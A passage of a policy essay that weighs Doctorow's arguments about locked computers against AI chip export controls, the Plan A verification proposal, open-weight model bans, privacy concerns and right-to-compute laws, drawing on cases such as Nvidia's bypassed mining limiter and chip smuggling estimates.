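The closest test so far is a limit that Nvidia put on its gaming cards. In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners, who earn coins by repeating one kind of calculation, were buying up cards meant for gamers. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on 18 February that the software for the new RTX 3060 would detect the mining of Ethereum, a leading cryptocurrency, and roughly halve the mining speed. Games, weather simulations and everything else would run normally. Nvidia had built something close to the machine that is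 impossible according to premise 1, though it slowed the unwanted program instead of blocking it.

The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February. By 16 March Nvidia had mistakenly released a driver without the full limit on mining (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Smith called the limit "Essentially a software security/DRM system". It failed as DRM had, because people who already had copies of the driver could pass them on after Nvidia withdrew it.

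Nvidia released a stronger version of its mining limit and extended it to most of its range. This version lasted longer, but mining software had recovered 70% of full speed by August 2021 and later reached 100% on nearly all the cards, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Harmer reported on 19 May 2022, in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*, that all three versions of the limit had been partly or wholly bypassed. The effort had lasted 15 months from announcement to defeat. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* noted that some programs promising to remove the limit were malware. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia then dropped the limit, as Shaver reported in *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*.

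This is good evidence for premise 3. Nvidia made the hardware, signed the software and wanted the limit to work, and the limit still failed. But the cards were in private homes, where nobody would ever inspect them, and one download could remove the limit from all of them. Unlocking even a single card also earned its owner money at once, about $5 a day by Smith's estimate, whereas someone who wants to train the 70-billion-parameter model gains almost nothing from unlocking one chip.

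Game consoles show that a lock can do much better when attackers have to work on each machine separately. Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in November 2013 and ran only approved games, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*. A researcher presented the first major break in March 2026, more than 12 years later. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived Xbox One receives its first major hack* (2026) reports that the break works only on the 2013 model and requires several physical changes to the console, and that most owners would not want to try it. Because a break like that doesn't spread as a download, using one on AI chips would mean delicate work on 2,000 separate devices, each worth as much as a car.

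The Xbox One is the most favorable example, though, and earlier Xboxes were hacked much sooner. Microsoft also let hobbyists run their own programs in an official developer mode, which removed one reason to attack the console. A government that wants AI chips has laboratories, money and a much stronger motive than console hackers. Once the government finds a hardware flaw, the manufacturer may be unable to repair chips already sold. Ansari cites SGX, the protected area in Intel's processors, as a warning because researchers broke its security repeatedly, notably between 2018 and 2020.

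He answers that a tamper-proof chip is probably out of reach, but inspectors may only need a chip that shows when it has been tampered with, as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. The film industry never had this option because nobody inspects homes for tampered players. Inspection for tampering works for data centres that admit inspectors, but does nothing about a smuggled chip in an undeclared warehouse.

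In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a redundant system of six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. A cheat who defeats the chips' security features still has to keep hundreds of employees quiet. But they also conclude that until researchers have made substantial progress, governments could probably get around the layers that depend on chips and monitoring devices.

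### Smuggled chips and the few companies that make them

Once somebody has unlocked a film, anyone can copy it for free. Nobody can copy an H100, though the model it trained can be copied, so buyers barred from having chips must smuggle real ones across a border, and many have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (computing power equal to that many H100s) into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power, and enough for 330 of the training runs worked out above at once. CNAS (2025) earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

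The export controls have leaked badly, but the controls that failed were mostly paperwork, because no law required those chips to report their location. Epoch AI's list of publicly alleged diversions comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of it. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and large cases are easier to notice than small ones. Still, a location check ought to reveal tens of thousands of chips missing from a few companies' data centres. Smuggling also makes chips more expensive, whereas a pirated film is cheaper than a legal one. Epoch AI puts resale prices as high as one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Even a leaky chip control achieves something if it doubles an opponent's costs, unlike a broken film lock.

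The small number of manufacturers also favours the regulator. A copy-protection scheme had to work on every make of PC and withstand anyone who could program one. For AI chips, O'Gara and colleagues point to Nvidia in design, TSMC of Taiwan in manufacturing, and ASML of the Netherlands as one of the few makers of the necessary machines. Even *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an article in From the New World, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, describes limits on hardware as "by far the most feasible". Its author worries that a state that insists on knowing everything about an industry will eventually want to run it.

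However, American law cannot require a meter in a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. As China's production grows, the small number of companies will make controls easier to enforce only if Beijing wants them too, which is why Plan A begins with a treaty.

Premise 3 also implies that each failure brings a stricter law. American policy followed that pattern for a while, with export controls in October 2022, tighter ones in October 2023 and a further restriction on the H20 in April 2025. But the government lifted the H20 restriction that July, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) records that President Trump also scrapped his predecessor's broadest chip rule and relaxed controls on the more powerful H200. Congress responded to the smuggling with the Chip Security Act, as Doctorow would have expected. Yet commercial interests can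 also lead governments to loosen chip controls, so the escalation he described is not automatic.

### Whether delay counts as success

If a film's copy protection is broken after a year, it has failed for good, because people will want the film for decades. Computer games are a partial exception, since most of their sales come in the first weeks. But the whole purpose of a chip control may be to delay AI, if the delay gives researchers time to make the technology safe.

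The most effective mechanisms will take time to develop. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that meters and similar features built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely. If chipmakers began today, these features would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. Software that checks a chip's location is much closer to being ready, and Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some monitoring devices to existing chips.

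Plan A therefore relies at first on finding the chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the planners' estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reader commenting under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying calculation, in which a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (the 80% range) without giving the United States clear evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without allowing for later detection.

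In theory, that many chips could complete the 70-billion-parameter run in about three hours. Even with 98.5% of the world's chips traced, a determined government could still train models like those that impressed people in 2024, though it would remain well behind the leaders. The plan depends on that gap being enough.

Plan A estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project would build an AI matching the top human experts before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement would collapse or badly weaken by then. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because both assume that the American government carries out the plan competently, and Plan A acknowledges that members of its own team had different intuitions about covert projects. But if the estimates are even roughly right, politics is a bigger danger to the controls than circumvention is.

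### Better algorithms and scattered training

Another objection is that chips may come to matter less, which would weaken the controls even if nobody could break them. Chatham House argues that developers now improve AI by making algorithms more efficient as well as by adding computing power. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors despite the export controls. If better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given result every year, the run that took 2,000 H100s would take about two after ten years. Astral Codex Ten accepts the point, and says that no agreement could be checked once a university's equipment is enough to train a dangerous AI. Plan A is meant to be complete before then.

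Developers can also train a model across many sites, so that no single building looks suspicious. In April 2026 Ansari reported that start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and over ordinary internet connections. Three months later Astral Codex Ten put the largest such run at about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, and that run still used AI chips. Limits on the links between chips are useless once developers can train across sites without fast links. A meter inside each chip would keep counting wherever the chip was, although somebody would have to add up the totals.

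Metering chips does not protect against better algorithms, and this has already led to calls for stricter rules. One commenter on *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project post that announced Plan A, argued that limits on data centres would fail because researchers would discover and publish a far more efficient method. He wanted penalties for researchers who share such discoveries. One of the plan's authors objected that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was "open to doing the more hardcore thing" if there were political support and a way to reduce the harm. Anti-circumvention law had already expanded in the same way, from protecting locks to restricting speech.

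## Whether controls would reach home computers and open-weight models

Premise 4 is a forecast. Doctorow said that copyright was only the first case, and that more powerful interests would demand the same locks on computers. Governments are asking for controls on AI chips, but a rule for data centres doesn't restrict anyone's own computer. Open-weight models are the most likely reason for such rules to spread to home computers, because a model is a file that people can copy, which makes it harder to control than a physical chip.

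### A model is a file

One H100 would need about 500 years to train the 70-billion-parameter model, but the finished model takes up only 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A home connection of 100 megabits a second can download that in a little over three hours. Anyone with the file has the result of all that training and can share copies of it.

An open-weight model has no lock to break, unlike a film studio's copy-protected film, so premise 3 needs little argument. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall a published model, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. A developer who learns a month after release that a model helps people make pathogens can do little more than take down the official copy.

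But a model is much harder to make than a song. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, says the latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, so only a few organisations can make one, and a government can easily find them. Models also go out of date. Few people would choose one from 2023 for serious work, though people still want songs from 1975. If a government stopped new releases, the old copies would therefore matter less each year, even if none were deleted. The decline would take a while, since people can improve an old model with newer methods.

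### Release, hosting and refusal

A government could forbid developers to release a model's parameters, forbid websites and cloud companies to host them, or require computers that cannot run the model. A release ban would affect a small number of developers. A hosting ban would affect many more companies, and Doctorow's warnings about network censorship apply to it because it resembles the blocking of pirate sites proposed in SOPA. The third rule is the only one that would require the machine Doctorow said nobody could build, and the only one that would change what an owner's computer does with a file already on it.

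No government appears to have proposed such a computer for AI models. The argument in 2026 has been about release and hosting.

In July the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, according to Masnick (2026) in *open weights*, a collection of his Techdirt posts. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. In the copy Microsoft (2026) posted, the signatories argue that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem that spreads AI into every sector, not on any one frontier model. The essay *Responsibility follows control* counts more than 230 signatories. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

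Masnick's headline accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". That is unfair to a rule that only tests models, but the suspicion has a basis. If a capable model can pass only with safeguards that users cannot remove, no capable open-weight model will pass, and the test becomes a ban on releasing the models people most want. The American government's treatment of Claude Fable shows how this could happen. According to Alexander, officials let Anthropic release the model again once the company promised extra safeguards against hacking and terrorism, a promise the publisher of an open-weight model can't make.

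Earlier attempts to control AI mostly exempted open models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that the Biden administration's export controls on model parameters covered only closed models. The Trump administration dropped that rule in 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, included open models, which caused an intense backlash, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The decision may rest with the Chinese government anyway, since most leading open-weight models are Chinese. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that the world must "encourage open source and openness", and some observers took this as a promise. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

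Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would ban all trade in AI models with China, including open ones. The US government has done much less. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of procurement bans, support for American competitors, and technical defences meant to stop rivals from distilling American models, that is, training their own models on those models' answers. As of October, the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, despite two months of speculation that it would.

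*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Controls also face a constitutional problem in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. Anti-circumvention law raised the same question when it stopped people from publishing cryptographic keys, which are also numbers.

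### What Plan A would do to consumer hardware

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction", is the most detailed proposal that combines chip controls with a release ban. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips would all register with the government and submit to inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips at any time. Until the cryptography for that is ready, the plan would rely on cruder kill switches.

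After 2030, the two governments would stop large companies from training new open-weight models, but nobody would search for the old ones. Companies would have to publish their research instead, so that anyone with enough computing power could build a comparable model. The planners predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less confident, noting that a government could adopt the ban without requiring companies to publish, and that foreign companies generally obey when Washington tells them to block American users.

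These controls concern data centres and large companies. Home computers matter because enough of them, linked together, could in principle replace a data centre. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. That is hundreds of millions of machines, and Alexander reasonably says that not even the Chinese government could enlist so many in secret.

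The planners worry about a large increase in the number of machines. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, they would consider tradable limits on it, a redesign of consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or both. If they did both, the limits would apply only to chips of the old design. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom.

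Algorithmic progress matters as well as hardware growth. An algorithm that halves the operations needed for a frontier model has the same effect as doubling the number of laptops, and under Plan A everyone would read about the algorithm. If such an algorithm appeared every year, the 5 to 10% would shrink to about 1% in three years, even with no growth in hardware. Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, but it's hard to see how inspectors would slow the use of a published idea.

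A consumer computer that does everything except train AI is very close to the machine that premise 1 rules out. Alexander thinks this redesign is more likely than a tax, but doesn't explain how it would work. There are two obvious ways to attempt it.

Manufacturers could weaken the parts that training needs most, such as the circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once, or the connection to memory. The chip could still train a model, but too slowly to matter. Premise 1 doesn't count against a slow chip, and this one would contain no hidden software. But running a model uses the same multiplications as training one. A laptop too slow for training would probably run AI poorly too, and it would be worse for games, which now use the multiplication circuits to sharpen their pictures.

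The other way is to keep the fast circuits and add something that recognises training and stops it. Customers would much prefer this, but it is what Doctorow warned about. The mechanism would have to distinguish forbidden arithmetic from permitted arithmetic on hundreds of millions of privately owned machines that no inspector will ever see. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining failed in those conditions within 15 months. Some of Alexander's readers saw the problem at once, including one who asked how anybody could ban linear algebra only when it is used for AI, and concluded that the chip would need a smart agent watching it.

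Other readers replied that AI chips and gaming chips have been diverging, so a regulator could restrict AI chips and ignore gaming chips. That is true of whole systems, but less true of single chips. A top gaming card is probably less than ten times slower than an H100. The differences are larger in memory and in the links that let thousands of chips work together, so a regulator should base the restrictions on those.

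Plan A could also affect hobbyists by limiting the resale of used chips. One reader had built a home computer cheaply from old server parts and hoped to do so again. Chips that now cost $40,000 will eventually be cheap second-hand, but under Plan A their owners could not simply list them on an auction site. The reader would accept controls on hardware too powerful to run at home, if the threshold rises as technology improves.

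### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander's main defence of Plan A is that governments already regulate other industries this way. In the United States, factories that make Xanax or Adderall and pharmacies that sell them must register and submit to inspections. Pharmacies also enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. Doctors and patients suffer from the paperwork and from occasional severe shortages, but nobody else notices. Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. Chip factories should be easier to supervise than Xanax factories because there are fewer of them.

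He adds that the Trump administration had already imposed much of this in January 2026, when it required chipmakers to check the identities of their customers and their customers' customers for certain exports. He says hardly anyone who called Plan A dystopian had complained about that requirement.

He concedes three drawbacks: heavier regulation of the chip industry, a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware, and the end of new open-weight models. He thinks the last may be a small loss, because if a leading model costs $10 billion to train in 2030, companies might not give it away even if the law allowed it.

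The comparison works well for factories. American drug law also led to no-knock raids and sniffer dogs, as Alexander acknowledges, but largely because people can grow or cook drugs in secret, and nobody can make an H100 chip at home. The comparison works less well for users. A pharmacy database records that a patient takes Xanax, but a data centre running someone's AI model processes everything they ask it, including questions they wouldn't ask a doctor.

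### Open weights as protection for privacy

One reviewer of Plan A objected that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes, that China may see no need for the deal, and that it would make surveillance easy. To verify compliance, inspectors would have physical access to the computers that run AI models and could read the data passing through them. Plan A predicts that most of the economy will depend on AI by then, so the reviewer compares this access to letting the government read every file on everyone's computer.

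Plan A includes a safeguard, "zero data retention", under which AI companies don't store what consumers type. But the reviewer calculates that it would cover little of the computing power. The plan would reserve up to 100,000 H100-equivalents for inference with full zero retention and up to 100 million for a weaker, probabilistic version, while up to 100 billion, a million times the fully protected amount, would have no such protection. He also notes that the plan has elaborate deterrents against a government leaving the agreement, but none against one that stays in and quietly drops the privacy rules.

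The ban on new open-weight models adds to his worry, because people could then run advanced AI only on the monitored computers. A defender of the plan objected that only a few technically skilled people run models at home. The reviewer answered that a medium-sized company can run an open model on its own servers, and that customers can choose a provider that specialises in privacy. He also borrowed an argument from the debate over encryption. If a fair number of ordinary people use a private tool, using it doesn't make anyone look suspicious, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to. The second point seems stronger than the first, since an option is valuable even to people who never use it, but it protects them only while the open models are good enough to be worth switching to.

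Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that Plan A "would still work OK without the open-weights ban" and with much more zero-retention computing. He asked whether any rival plan offered less surveillance, apart from the one that halts AI development. When another reader predicted that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, one of the planners agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought better biological defences might prevent the worst for long enough.

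That concession is large because, if the chip controls can work without the ban, the ban has to be justified separately, by the risk of misuse by terrorists and criminals rather than the risk of a secret race between governments. The reviewer also concedes that the chance of strong open-weight models surviving the coming years is "pretty low", because he expects governments to ban them too early with or without Plan A.

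### Whether an exemption for small computers would last

Doctorow considered a possible exception for aircraft and nuclear plants. He disliked the precedent of giving regulators the only keys to the software, but considered the exception because he guessed that such rules might not "leak out into other areas of daily life", since no-notice inspections and reporting duties already set those industries apart. A building with 100,000 AI chips is more like a power station than a laptop, and Plan A would send inspectors to it.

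In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and other researchers who want to regulate computing power proposed that controls should exclude small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the race to superintelligence stopped, suggested in 2025 that monitoring might begin above eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. That much equipment costs about $300,000, so almost every home would be exempt.

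Whether the exemption survives depends on which worries the regulator more, people training powerful models or people running them. Home computers are nowhere near able to train a frontier model, but they can soon run one of similar ability that someone else has trained. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to score well on the tests.

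More recent figures cover open-weight models of any size, including those too big for a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Matching a large open model on a home computer takes longer. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman 2026) forecasts about 18 months before a model running on one gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models.

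So if a model that can break into banks appears in a data centre this winter, a comparable one may be running on gaming computers in about two years, provided that developers keep releasing weights. An exemption for small computers would then cover the machines that worried people most. Regulators who had allowed the release could do little except ask for computers that refuse to run certain files. A ban on releasing weights would remove most of the pressure for such computers, because there would be no new model files for them to block. People who want both open-weight models and unlocked home computers may find that defending open-weight models makes it harder to keep home computers unlocked. They could avoid choosing between the two if defences against hacking and disease improve quickly enough, as the planner who answered the pandemic objection hoped.

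### Right-to-compute laws and 3D printers

Some states have tried to block the spread of controls in advance. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in 2025, according to Pluribus News, and legislators introduced a similar bill in New Hampshire. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires state restrictions on owning or using computers for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". A state rule that put locks on every laptop would probably fail this demanding test.

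Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) would not stop Plan A. A state law cannot override a treaty or an act of Congress, and preventing an AI catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest if a court believed the danger was real. The words "lawful purposes" also leave a gap, since a legislature can make a purpose unlawful. The act requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, that an AI system controls. Its supporters therefore drew a line rather like Doctorow's, placing special rules on such infrastructure and leaving everyone else free.

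Outside AI, his forecast has held up well. In 2011 he expected 3D-printed weapon parts to lead somebody to demand locked computers, and in early 2026 legislators in California, New York and Washington State proposed that 3D printers carry software to detect gun parts and refuse to print them. Such a printer would be almost exactly his impossible machine, and it is an ordinary household device. A printer receives a list of movements with no description of the object's purpose, and a short metal or plastic tube may be part of a gun or a lamp. Software could catch exact copies of known designs, but a user could alter the shape slightly or print it in pieces. Many printers also run open-source firmware that their owners can replace, so a state would have to forbid replacing it for the lock to work.
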